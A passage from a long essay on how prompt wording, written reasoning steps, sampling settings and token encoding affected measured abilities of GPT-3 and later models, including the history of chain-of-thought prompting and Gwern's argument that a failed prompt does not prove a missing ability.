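Gwern also offers a simple model of how likely a written solution is to be correct. Suppose a problem takes n steps, the model gets each step right with probability P, and any mistake ruins the answer. If mistakes are independent, then

probability of a correct answer = Pⁿ

With five steps and P = 0.9, the chance of getting every step right is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. With P = 0.99, it is 0.95. A modest improvement on each step therefore makes a large difference to the result. This may also explain why small models gain little from the method, since at P = 0.5 they would finish a five-step problem correctly only 3% of the time.

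Pⁿ shrinks as n grows, so the formula alone doesn't explain why steps help. They help only when Pⁿ is greater than q, the model's chance of success when it answers at once. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3's q for two-digit multiplication was about 0.29. A five-step method would beat that if each step succeeded more than 78% of the time, which is plausible for steps like 740 plus 148.

The same calculation shows how much a human can help. Suppose GPT-3 gets 90% of steps right, and a player notices every mistake and has it try that step once more. If the two attempts are independent, both fail only 1% of the time, and the chance of getting through five steps rises from 59% to 95%, though the model is no better at arithmetic. The true gain would be smaller, because a model that misunderstands a step will probably misunderstand it again. Still, transcripts in which a person reacts to each step can't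 show how well GPT-3 would do alone.

### Replacing the human guide with a phrase

Reynolds and McDonell wanted to automate the procedure, because nobody can hold a conversation for each of thousands of test questions. They argued that GPT-3 had already learned many ways of working through a problem, so a general phrase might be enough to trigger one. Their main example was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", placed after the question.

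When the model writes freely, the tester can't know in advance where the reasoning will end or whether it will end in a clear answer. To get one, they calculated after each new token how likely GPT-3 was to continue with the words "Thus, the correct answer is". When that probability peaked, they inserted the words and let the model complete the sentence.

They demonstrated the phrase by asking GPT-3 for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x*x. The correct answer is 81, because f(3) is 9 and f(9) is 81. At temperature zero, GPT-3 correctly rewrote f(f(3)) as f(3*3), but then expanded this to 3*3*3 instead of 3*3*3*3 and got 27. It then wrote that f(3) is 9, which is correct, and that f(f(3)) is therefore 27.

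The paper prints this without saying that the answer is wrong. The error illustrates the paper's warning about early verdicts well. The text already contains 27 before the line with the correct value of f(3), and GPT-3 repeated 27 instead of squaring 9.

The paper's other two reasoning examples use a question from an American college entrance exam, which asks for the pair of words related in the same way as "braggart" and "modesty". With the splitting phrase, GPT-3 listed sensible steps for solving such questions but didn't carry them out. With a template that goes through the options one at a time, it defined "fledgling" and "experience", and the example ends there. The three examples show that a fixed phrase could make GPT-3 write in steps, but none shows it reaching a correct answer, and the paper has no scores to indicate whether writing in steps improved its answers.

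### The measurements of 2021 and 2022

The scores came from other researchers. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Maxwell Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before giving the final answer. On one task, evaluating a polynomial such as 2x² − 3x + 1 for a given x, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1% with solved examples in the prompt, and from 31.8% to 50.7% with fine-tuning.

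Jason Wei and colleagues gave the technique its lasting name in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). (He is not the Wei who reversed the labels in few-shot prompts.) They wrote eight solved examples in which the reasoning came before the answer, and compared them with the same examples without the reasoning. Their best-known test was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems that OpenAI had published in 2021. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, went from 17.9% to 56.9% when the examples included reasoning. OpenAI's own system, trained for the task, had scored 55%, and a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 had scored 60%.

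They also tested whether the extra tokens helped only by giving the model more passes. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots, or putting it after the answer, gave about the same scores as answering immediately. The content and position of the steps both mattered, as the working-memory explanation predicts. Models much smaller than about 100 billion parameters gained little or nothing. These models often wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense, as one would expect if their P was too low.

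In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues removed the examples from the prompt. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then used a second prompt to extract the answer from what the model wrote. With text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of easier multi-step word problems.

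| Test by | Model | Task | Immediate answer | Steps first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nye and colleagues | Google model, examples in the prompt | Polynomials | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Nye and colleagues | Google model, fine-tuned | Polynomials | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Jason Wei and colleagues | PaLM, eight examples | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Kojima and colleagues | text-davinci-002, no examples | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
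| Kojima and colleagues | text-davinci-002, no examples | MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% |

Kojima and colleagues also tested other phrases on MultiArith, including one they credit to Reynolds and McDonell, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." It scored 72.2%, so the phrase that had produced 27 in 2021 worked nearly as well as "Let's think step by step", at least on a newer model. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as adding nothing.

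These results are much better evidence than the dialogues, because the problems were fixed in advance and no human guided the model. But most of the large gains came from models that didn't exist in July 2020. Kojima and colleagues also ran the original GPT-3 on MultiArith. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised its score from a few per cent to roughly 20 per cent, while smaller models in the same family hardly improved. The players were right that the 2020 model could do more arithmetic than its immediate answers suggested, but without someone to guide it, it still failed most of these problems.

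### Who discovered it

Gwern says that others have repeatedly "rediscovered" the technique since July 2020, first at EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, and then in several academic groups that gave it names such as scratchpad and chain of thought. The Atlantic brought this account to a much wider audience in April 2026 with *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI "Reasoning"*, in which the journalist Alex Reisner argues that the AI industry is "just copying a trick" the players invented.

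The players' posts are from 2020, and the Google paper appeared in January 2022, but some retellings get these dates wrong. AI Prompt Packs' *How 4chan Gamers Discovered AI Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google* dates the players' discovery to 2022 and Google's to 2023. Nolan's *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did* also dates the players' work to 2022, but dates the Google paper to January 2024. The errors matter because players who started in 2022 could hardly have anticipated a paper from January of that year.

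The players have a strong claim to being the first to get worked solutions from a large general-purpose model by prompting alone. The general idea was older. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Wang Ling and colleagues trained a model to write out a rationale for algebra problems. Other researchers had built special networks for reasoning in several stages. The players discovered that GPT-3 could write out its steps without special training or a special design.

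It is harder to say whether the later research depended on them. In an online debate, one sceptic argued that anyone who wanted a language model to do maths would try writing out the steps. According to this person, people inside the laboratories had discussed the idea many times, and it became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, so the players had almost no effect on the pace of progress. The other side replied that several sources trace the idea to AI Dungeon, and that for some years only a small circle knew about it.

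The sceptic's account of timing fits the measurements, since the original GPT-3 gained much less from the phrase than text-davinci-002 did. Researchers would naturally take up the method only once it produced impressive scores. Outsiders can't easily check private discussions in laboratories, but part of the players' influence is on record. Reynolds and McDonell cited KaryoKleptid and Robertson in February 2021, and Kojima and colleagues tested Reynolds and McDonell's phrase the following year. This is good evidence that the dialogues influenced one line of the research. It isn't evidence that Nye or Jason Wei got the idea from 4chan, or that the research would have come later without the game.

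### With and without written steps in 2026

Users no longer need a wolf goddess character or a special phrase to get a model to write out its steps. Gwern says that by 2023 it was standard to train models on worked solutions that models had written themselves. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) dates the rise of "large reasoning models", language models with special training in reasoning, to around 2024. It reports that one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026. Reisner's "just copying" therefore leaves out a lot. A prompt can only draw on habits a model already has, but this training strengthens the habit of writing out steps and changes how well the model does it. The Quanta essay also says the science of what these models are doing is far from settled.

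Researchers can still measure what a model can do without writing out the steps. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Woodruff and colleagues measure this as a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Gwern's directory summarizes their estimate as about three minutes. Problems of that length take far longer than the sums GPT-3 got wrong in AI Dungeon, but far less time than an open problem in mathematics. The best models of 2026 can evidently do a fair amount when answering immediately, but they still rely on intermediate work for long tasks.

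A model may not always do that work in text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth" to operate outside the usual sequential reasoning. In published research on recurrent depth, a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces the next token. If Astra works similarly, it can use more computation on a hard token than on an easy one, which GPT-3 could do only by writing more words.

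## Sampling settings, text encoding and altered models: failures the tester causes

Some false failures had causes other than wording and missing steps. Gwern's rule of thumb was that GPT-3's errors usually had one of four causes: a weak prompt, too little room for text, a text encoding that hid information the model needed, or random sampling. He would consider whether language models can't do a task at all only after ruling these out. He also warned against testing GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, whose makers had altered the model.

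Lack of room is the simplest of these causes. A task that needed many long examples could fail because they didn't fit into GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens. Testers could do little about this except shorten the text, but they had more control over the other causes.

### Temperature and ranking

Temperature sets how strongly the sampling program favours likely tokens. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the program picks that token with probability

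pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. At T = 1 the model's probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures widen the gaps, so that two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the program always picks the likelier one.

Gwern recommended a high temperature for fiction and a low one for questions with a right answer. Sampling at a high temperature regularly picks tokens with a low probability, which is undesirable in arithmetic. But a temperature of zero can also miss the most likely answer, because the most likely first token doesn't always lead to it.

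Suppose a user asks who wrote *Frankenstein*, and the model gives "John" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "Mary" 0.4 (these figures are invented). After "John", it spreads its probability evenly over ten surnames, so each full name has a probability of 0.06. After "Mary", it gives "Shelley" a probability of 1. The most likely complete answer is "Mary Shelley", at 0.4. But at temperature zero, the program picks "John" and then one of the ten surnames, and returns the same wrong name however often the user asks.

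At temperature 1, a single attempt gives "Mary Shelley" 40% of the time. The chance that 20 attempts all miss it is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. To choose among the 20, the user could use the "best of" option in OpenAI's API, which generated n completions and returned the one to which the model assigned the highest likelihood. It would return "Mary Shelley" whenever that answer appeared among the completions. For questions with one right answer, Gwern suggested a high temperature and n = 20, if the user could pay for 20 completions.

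In the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, one commenter claimed that critics had produced some of the GPT-3 errors then circulating by setting the temperature to zero, which gave a wrong answer every time, when ranking would nearly always have found the right one. The commenter didn't list the cases. Another participant replied that GPT-3 with ranking is a different algorithm from GPT-3 without it, so people shouldn't be surprised to see different results. That seems right to me, and both sides seem to have made the mistake of attributing their results to GPT-3 alone rather than to GPT-3 with particular settings.

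Ranking can also make results worse. It picks the sample the model rates most probable, so if that is a wrong answer, drawing 20 samples will only return it more reliably. Gwern found that ranking brought the smaller models' output closer to Davinci's in quality, but made Davinci's own poems more likely to loop or repeat famous verse. He couldn't get a new version of "Jabberwocky" with any setting.

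The forum discussion began with the opposite worry, that AI Dungeon players were fooling themselves by retrying until they liked the result. A player who retries until a sum comes out right is supplying the answer himself, but ranking completions by likelihood follows a fixed rule that doesn't use the correct answer. One participant suggested saving the discarded completions along with the chosen one, so that readers could see how good the model was without the selection.

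### How tokens split numbers and hide letters

GPT-3's tokens come from a compression method called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, until it has about 50,000 pieces. Common words become one token and rare ones become several. The model receives only a number for each token, so nothing in its input shows that "nine" has four letters.

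This works well for most English, but it divides numbers oddly. The blog post *bpe blues +* works through the four-digit numbers. The encoding splits 3500 into 35 and 00, 4500 into 4 and 500, and 4761 into 4, 76 and 1. About 2% of four-digit numbers are a single token, 96% are two tokens and 2% are three.

GPT-3 receives 3500 as the tokens "35" and "00" but 4500 as "4" and "500", so the digits don't line up as they do when a child writes one number above the other to add them. To add the numbers, GPT-3 has to have learned how many digits each token stands for and where they belong. Commas remove much of this irregularity because no token for digits extends across a comma, so 3,500 and 4,500 both split after the thousands digit.

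Brockman tested thousands of sums of widely different sizes. According to Gwern, writing the numbers with commas improved GPT-3's accuracy several-fold, and adding dollar signs improved it further. In one of Gwern's own dialogues, GPT-3 failed badly at arithmetic without commas but often got it exactly right with commas and a low temperature. OpenAI's published arithmetic scores came from numbers without commas, so they probably understate what the model could do.

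Besides better encoding, another possible reason for the gain is that people may use commas more in text where the sums are correct, such as accounts and reports. The extra benefit from dollar signs also suggests this, since a dollar sign hardly changes how the digits split.

A later experiment makes the encoding explanation look incomplete. In *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, Akyürek and Akyürek (2022) tested a version of Codex, a relative of GPT-3 trained on computer code, with three solved additions in the prompt and 100 problems for each length of number. They put a comma or space between all the digits, which should have made the digits as easy as possible for the model to distinguish, but it failed at additions it had managed in the ordinary format. Scores recovered much of the loss when the model was made to write out each column and carry, but they stayed below those for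 plain numbers.

The two results don't directly contradict each other. Brockman put commas every three digits, as people normally do, while 1,3,4 is an unusual way to write 134. The models also differed. But the second experiment shows that a clearer encoding can make results worse overall if the text becomes unfamiliar, and that a tester can't assume in advance which format will work best.

A space at the end of a prompt can change GPT-3's answer. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), a list of tests published that August, includes a prompt about a court that calls sixty potential jurors and releases 38, "resulting in a jury of". The prompt accidentally ended in a space, and GPT-3 continued with "twelve", a stray page number and more wrong figures. Without the space, it gave the correct number, 22. Most of GPT-3's tokens for words include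 the space before the word, so a prompt that already ends in a space leads to a combination of tokens that is rare in ordinary text.

The problem is worse for tasks that depend on letters. Gwern reports that GPT-3 solved anagrams much better when spaces separated the letters. He also reports that it failed at acrostics, poems in which the first letters of the lines spell a word, until he spelled out the relevant letters. These fixes use about three times as many tokens, which leaves less room for examples.

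No such fix worked for rhyme. Spelling is a poor guide to sound in English, and the tokens hide even the spelling. Gwern tried separated letters and phonetic symbols without much success, and other users tried hard to prove him wrong and failed. He predicted that no clever prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently. So even Gwern, who claimed that sampling can't prove an absence, inferred one when he had many failed attempts and a good explanation for them. It also seems unfair to blame the tester here, because the encoding is part of the model and a user who wants a rhyming poem can't avoid it.

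### Marcus and Davis's questions

The best-known dispute over an altered model began with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, and Ernest Davis, who later tested the "yo be real" prompt. Marcus and Davis (2020) wrote in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review, that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about".

OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so they first tried their questions in AI Dungeon. They dropped the questions that the game answered sensibly and kept no record of them. Douglas Summers-Stay, who had access to the API, ran the rest for them on GPT-3 itself. Marcus and Davis published all his results as part of their own study, though people sometimes present those results as a rebuttal.

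AI Dungeon was a poor place to look for GPT-3's failures. Walton's company had fine-tuned the model and, by his account, also blocked certain tokens, cut completions off at certain points and given it only about the last 1,000 tokens of a story. Players couldn't use ranking. If Marcus and Davis pasted their questions in as custom openings, GPT-2 wrote the replies, so they were screening out questions that GPT-2 could handle.

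Marcus and Davis judged 71 of Summers-Stay's 157 runs on GPT-3 to be successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. Gwern summarizes this as GPT-3 solving half of the questions on which the game had failed. That is about right for runs, but Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once at temperature zero and once at 0.7 with a penalty for repeating words. This table sorts the published verdicts by prompt for the 75 pairs of runs, counting flawed answers as unsuccessful.

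| | Success at temperature 0.7 | No success at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at temperature zero | 18 | 27 |
| No success at temperature zero | 5 | 25 |

GPT-3 succeeded on 45 of the 75 prompts at temperature zero and on only 23 at the more random setting. It succeeded on 50 in at least one of the two runs. A critic who had used only the more random setting would have reported that GPT-3 failed on more than two-thirds of the prompts, even though it could handle two-thirds of them.

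Some of the failures are debatable, too. In one prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup with his eyeglasses. GPT-3 had him ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this wrong because nobody does that in a restaurant, but the situation in the prompt is just as unrealistic. In another, a cat tires of waiting for a mouse and eats cat food instead, which is sensible, but the run counts as a failure because the text then turns to a pig. Longer and more random completions are more likely to go wrong in this way, which probably explains part of the difference between the settings.

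Some of the successes would have occurred even without the differences between AI Dungeon and the original model. Suppose a model answers each question correctly half the time, at random. If a tester keeps only the questions the model gets wrong on the first attempt, the model will still get about half of those right on the second. AI Dungeon sampled randomly, so a rerun in the game would also have produced successes. Nobody reported such a rerun, so the share due to Walton's changes is unknown.

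Marcus and Davis were open about most of this. They wrote that they had designed the questions to be hard, that the sample was neither representative nor systematic, and that the totals were "essentially meaningless". They also asked other researchers not to use the list as a benchmark. Their case did not rest on a failure rate. GPT-3 correctly counted frogs joining and leaving a log, but then gave 15 as the total for a shelf that started with 15 trophies, lost five and gained one. They wrote that this "takes the shine off" the earlier successes. A mistake like that matters to anyone who wants to rely on a system, even if another prompt would have avoided it.

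Their most memorable example is weaker than it looks, because the prompt may have contributed to the failure. In it, a thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead." Grape juice is harmless, but the wording sounds like a story about accidental poisoning.

Neither randomness nor AI Dungeon's changes can account for GPT-3's failures on the eclipse questions. In the four prompts, an astronaut on the near or far side of the Moon looks towards the Earth during a solar or lunar eclipse. GPT-3 got all eight runs wrong, across both settings. When she is on the far side, for instance, the correct answer is that she can't see the Earth. Eight failures with closely related wording don't prove that every prompt would fail.

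Selection can affect a critic's evidence as well as an enthusiast's. Davis describes his later collection, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically". He left out about ten runs in which GPT-3 correctly handled a story about two children and a cat. In 2020 it had failed on that story at both settings.

### Log-probabilities and the parity test

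A wrong answer contains little information. At temperature zero, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 49% and one that gives it 0.01% may make the same mistake. OpenAI's API let users tell these cases apart, because it could report the probability of each token in a completion and of the most likely alternatives.

It reported them as logarithms, called log-probabilities. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, 0.5 has −0.69 and 0.01 has −4.61. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a whole answer is easy to score. In the *Frankenstein* example, "Mary Shelley" scores −0.92 in total and each wrong name scores −2.81, so ranking picks her.

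Gwern used log-probabilities to see whether a prompt was improbable under the model, to find where a completion went wrong, and to check how close the model had come to the right answer. The last use needs care because a model may divide its probability between "2", "two" and "There are two". This check works best when only a few answers are possible.

One such task is parity, in which the model receives a string of ones and zeros and must say whether the number of ones is odd or even. The question *how well can the gpt architecture solve the parity task*, posted on LessWrong, gave examples such as 11 → 0 and 1101 → 1, where 1 stands for an odd count. Changing any digit reverses the answer, so a model can't solve the task reliably with only approximate information about the string.

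Gwern tried this on GPT-3 with spaces between the digits, to rule out the encoding as the cause. The model mostly copied the previous line. The probabilities of 0 and 1 stayed at almost exactly 50:50 no matter how many solved examples he added, and he saw no sign that the model was learning from them.

That is much better evidence of a missing ability than a run of wrong answers. If GPT-3 had been picking up the rule slowly, the probability of the correct digit should have risen above one half even while it still made many mistakes. Gwern didn't publish the number of strings he tried, so he could have missed a small effect, though not a large one.

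Even so, the test covered only immediate answers. Parity is easy to compute step by step, by starting with 0 and switching between 0 and 1 at each 1 in the input. Gwern later added that such a procedure might work. Other users tried it and reported that GPT-3 followed it almost perfectly.

Occasional slips do a lot of damage here. If each step goes wrong independently with probability e, two errors cancel out, and the chance of a correct result after n steps is

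(1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

If a model has a 5% chance of getting each digit wrong, and the errors are independent, it will get all 12 digits right about 54% of the time. A tester who looked only at the final answers could mistake a model that does 95% of the steps correctly for one that is nearly guessing.

### Repeated sampling from base models in 2025

Researchers returned to this question once reasoning models became common. Companies make these models by rewarding a trained model for correct answers to maths and coding problems, a method called reinforcement learning. It raises scores a great deal, but this could mean either that the model has learned to solve new problems or that it more reliably finds solutions it could already produce.

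In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p = 0.01, the model will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

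The trained models did better when k was small, but with many attempts the base models caught up and then solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made existing solutions more likely, and had even made some unreachable. They read some of the reasoning to check that the base models weren't just guessing the right numbers by luck. Their results apply to the models and training methods they tested, and later training may well add new solutions.

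Gwern's view of GPT-3 would lead one to expect this of a base model, but to use pass@k in practice, the experimenter needs to know the correct answer to recognise it among hundreds of wrong ones. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to do without both the answers and the extra training by using only the base model's own probabilities.

They raised the probability of each whole completion to a power, such as 4, which made likely completions far more likely. In the *Frankenstein* example, this gives "Mary Shelley" a weight of 0.4⁴ and each of the ten other answers 0.06⁴, so "Mary Shelley" is chosen 99.5% of the time. But lowering the temperature to 0.25 applies the same power to each token separately, and the program still picks "John" first 84% of the time.

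No computer can list every possible completion, so Karan and Du approximated the method by repeatedly rewriting part of a completion and using the likelihood of the whole to decide whether to keep the change. On maths, coding and science questions, base models came close to the scores of versions trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat them, but they had to generate several times as much text. The method depends on the model giving the full text of a correct answer a high likelihood, so it won't help with something the model consistently gets wrong.

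## The argument that a failed prompt does not show a missing ability

Gwern summarized the lesson of these experiments in a heading on his GPT-3 page, "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". He explained that GPT-3 may fail because the prompt is poorly written, the prompt has too few examples, or the sampling settings are bad. He wrote, "The question is not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works." Sabeti similarly warned in *GPT-3*, his post with the four story prompts, that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work".

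Gwern has edited his page many times, but the heading was already there in the summer of 2020, when a LessWrong user who was trying GPT-3 through AI Dungeon quoted it and the lines below it in their current form. The claim is therefore older than Reynolds and McDonell's translation scores and the first measurements of written steps. Gwern based it on his own experience of fixing prompts that other people had published as failures.

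### One success against any number of failures

The argument depends on Gwern's reading of "GPT-3 can do X" as the claim that at least one prompt, with suitable settings, gets GPT-3 to do X. A single working prompt proves such a claim, but refuting it would require trying every possible prompt and finding that all of them fail. GPT-3 reads at most 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 51,000, so the number of possible prompts is finite but has more than 9,600 digits.

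Software testing has the same asymmetry. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1969 that testing shows the presence of bugs and not their absence. One failed test reveals a bug, but a program can pass any number of tests and still have one. Dijkstra wanted programmers to prove their programs correct by reasoning about the code. Similar reasoning can occasionally show that a language model lacks an ability. GPT-3 can't report what was in a sentence 3,000 tokens back, whatever the prompt, because the network no longer receives that sentence. But nobody understands GPT-3's parameters well enough to reason this way about most tasks, so people have to rely on testing.

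Gwern also compares GPT-3 with a child taking an IQ test. A child who dislikes the psychologist can easily fail on purpose, but hardly anyone does well by accident, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. This is a good reason to distrust a careless test, but low scores are still evidence. Psychologists build rapport with the child, check that the child speaks the language, and then take the result seriously.

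His other comparison is with surveys. The blogger Scott Alexander noted that about 4% of respondents will agree that lizard people rule the Earth, and some people report having had a fatal heart attack. Gwern points out that nobody concludes from this that the respondents can't think. But the example also weakens the first half of his heading, because if one sampled answer could prove the presence of knowledge, one survey answer could prove a sincere belief in lizard people. People usually ignore a rare absurd answer because it may come from boredom, a joke or a slip, and there are similar reasons to ignore a rare correct one.

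### How much a failure counts

A failed prompt can't refute the claim that some prompt works, but it can make the claim less likely. Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that GPT-3 has some ability. If it does, each prompt has a 30% chance of bringing the ability out, and if it doesn't, no prompt will work. After n independent failures, Bayes's rule gives

probability that the ability exists = 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.5)

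One failure lowers the probability that GPT-3 can do the task from 50% to 41%. Ten failures lower it to about 3%, at which point most people would reasonably say that it can't.

This calculation is reliable only if the attempts are independent. If the tester writes ten versions of one question that differ by a few words, whatever spoils the first will probably spoil the rest. In the extreme case, the ten failures count as one, and the probability stays at 41%. GPT-3's eight failures on Marcus and Davis's eclipse questions count as more than one independent failure but fewer than eight, since they came from four similar prompts at two settings each.

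The 30% was also a guess, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance that a prompt works if the ability exists | After 1 failure | After 10 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 49% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 50% | 47% | 27% |

Much of the disagreement between Gwern and the critics is about which row to use. People who expect a capable model to cope with any clear question will choose a figure of 30% or more and give up after a few attempts. A lower figure will seem right to those who have seen a translation succeed once two labels were added to the prompt. The figure can be estimated from how often ordinary prompts fail on tasks the model is known to manage. It also differs between models. GPT-4's score on Word in Context hardly changed with the layout of the prompt, so one failed prompt was stronger evidence of a missing ability in GPT-4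 than in GPT-3.

Running one prompt many times can put an upper limit on how often it succeeds. If 100 independent runs all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3%, because a rate of 3% would have produced at least one success 95% of the time. But this limit applies only to prompts like the one tested. Even if 100 plain-English requests to sort a list all fail, a prompt that imitates Python documentation, the format in which GPT-3 reportedly sorted best, might still succeed often.

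Writing for GPT-3 users in *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, tra38 accepts that there might always be another prompt that works, but recommends giving up for the time being once several different prompts have failed. By then it may be quicker to do the task by hand. This is sensible advice about how to spend time, but the failures aren't evidence that the ability is missing. Someone with more time or a better idea may still find a prompt that works.

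### When a success proves little

The other half of Gwern's heading, that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge, also holds only under certain conditions. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question will pick the right answer at least once in ten attempts about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

In the LessWrong discussion where Gwern's heading appeared, one user had asked AI Dungeon how many cookies there are on four plates with two cookies each. After about 20 tries, most of which gave the answer 4, the game produced "There are 4 cookies, so the answer is 8." The number is right, but the explanation doesn't support it, so this is weak evidence that the model could multiply. Another user presented the same problem as a textbook exercise, and the game's output was that there were four plates and therefore eight cookies. This is better evidence because the explanation fits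 the answer and the user didn't pick it out of 20 tries.

tra38 suggests that GPT-3 has to be right at least half the time to be useful, since the user can then keep rerunning a prompt until the correct answer appears. The threshold doesn't quite fit the reason given for it. A user who can recognise the correct answer can manage with a much lower rate, and one who can't won't know when to stop.

A prompt can also contain the solution, as Robertson's last question about recursion nearly did. Choosing a prompt by its test score also uses the answers, though less visibly. Suppose somebody tries 20 prompts on a test of 20 yes-or-no questions, and each prompt produces random guesses. The average score will be 50%, but the best of the 20 prompts will typically score about 70%. Anyone who reports only that prompt will seem to have found an ability. On the 638 questions of Word in Context, the best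 of 20 such prompts would score only about 54%, so this kind of luck can't explain the 69.3% that GPT-3 reached in August 2020.

Ethan Perez, Douwe Kiela and Kyunghyun Cho pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) that researchers who claimed to give a model only a handful of solved examples had often used many more to decide which prompt to report. When Perez, Kiela and Cho chose prompts using only the handful, those prompts did only slightly better than random choices and far worse than prompts chosen with extra examples.

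This weakens the claim that GPT-3 would have been equally useful to somebody who didn't already have correct answers. People often confuse that with the claim that a working prompt exists, which still stands if the prompt also works on new questions, however it was found. The usual precaution is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure the score on another.

### Unfalsifiable claims and human steering

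Critics could fairly complain that Gwern's argument lets enthusiasts blame the prompt for any failure by GPT-3. If no possible observation would count against the claim that GPT-3 has an ability, that claim gives us no information about the model.

The argument shows only that a failed prompt leaves open whether the model has the ability. Someone who thinks GPT-3 can play chess still has to produce a prompt with which it plays chess; pointing out that nobody has proved it can't is not enough. The argument applies equally to every other model, including the smallest version of GPT-2, on which hardly anyone spent as much effort as on GPT-3.

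A more specific version of the claim can also be tested. For example, someone could predict that an experienced user can find, within a day, a prompt of under 300 words that gets GPT-3 to answer 80% of new questions correctly without further help. If a few experienced users tried and failed, that would count against the prediction. Gwern's own prediction about rhyme was testable in the same way.

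Human steering is the harder problem. Gwern supposes that GPT-3, because it can follow instructions, could in principle carry out any computation if it had some external memory. If he is right, a prompt that spells out the whole procedure could get GPT-3 to do any task that a computer can do. Finding a prompt that works would then no longer show whether GPT-3 has the ability itself or is only following instructions. The parity test comes close to this, since GPT-3 succeeded only after users had told it how to keep count.

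As tra38 observes, sceptics want GPT-3 to solve a problem every time, while its supporters accept an occasional success and shift most of the problem-solving to the person designing the prompt. How much that person contributes varies. "Let's think step by step" is the same for every question and contains no arithmetic, so the arithmetic must come from the model. The three-part procedure for Word in Context was also the same for every question, but a person had worked out how to divide up the task. In Robertson's dialogue, a person reacted to each reply. It is therefore hard to interpret a report that GPT-3 can do something without knowing what the person did.

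### nostalgebraist's doubts

nostalgebraist, who agreed with much of Gwern's argument, made the most interesting criticism of it in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). The essay draws on long experience of running a Tumblr chatbot, which had published more than 80,000 posts using a series of ever larger models. It is an unfinished draft, and nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed all of it by the time it appeared.

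nostalgebraist thinks that prompts vastly underestimate language models, and gives a good reason. To predict the writing of many thousands of people well, GPT-3 has to make the mistakes each writer would make and leave out knowledge the writer lacks. A hungry mouse in a maze has every reason to use whatever abilities will get it to the food, but GPT-3's training gave it no comparable reason to answer a tester's question as well as possible. The essay therefore prefers tests that reward the right behaviour directly, such as fine-tuning.

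In one experiment, nostalgebraist did something similar to Gwern, but in defense of the smaller models. OpenAI's researchers had reported that models with 100 million parameters answered every question about a president with George Washington, and that models needed about 3 billion parameters to get the order of presidents right. nostalgebraist instead gave the GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates in office and checked how highly each model ranked the correct next name. The smaller models often ranked it among their ten most likely continuations. That is a lenient standard, since there are fewer than 50 presidents to choose from, but the result suggests that OpenAI's question had hidden some of what the small models had learned.

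Bad prompts can also make larger models look too good by comparison. A larger model is usually better both at the task and at working out which task the tester wants done. When its score goes up, people tend to attribute the whole increase to greater ability at the task. They may also spend more time improving prompts for the newest model than they did for older ones.

Gwern could accept most of this argument for better tests, but the deeper disagreement is about what those tests would find. The essay lists several ways to get half the questions on a maths exam wrong. A student may know only half the material, or may get tired. Language models more often fail at random, or because a question says "solve for x" where "find x" would have worked, or because they are imitating a weak student. A score of 50% gives a fair idea of what a human understands, but after reading tens of thousands of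 samples, nostalgebraist saw "no single, stable trove of skills" in the models, only largely unrelated stretches of successful and unsuccessful imitation.

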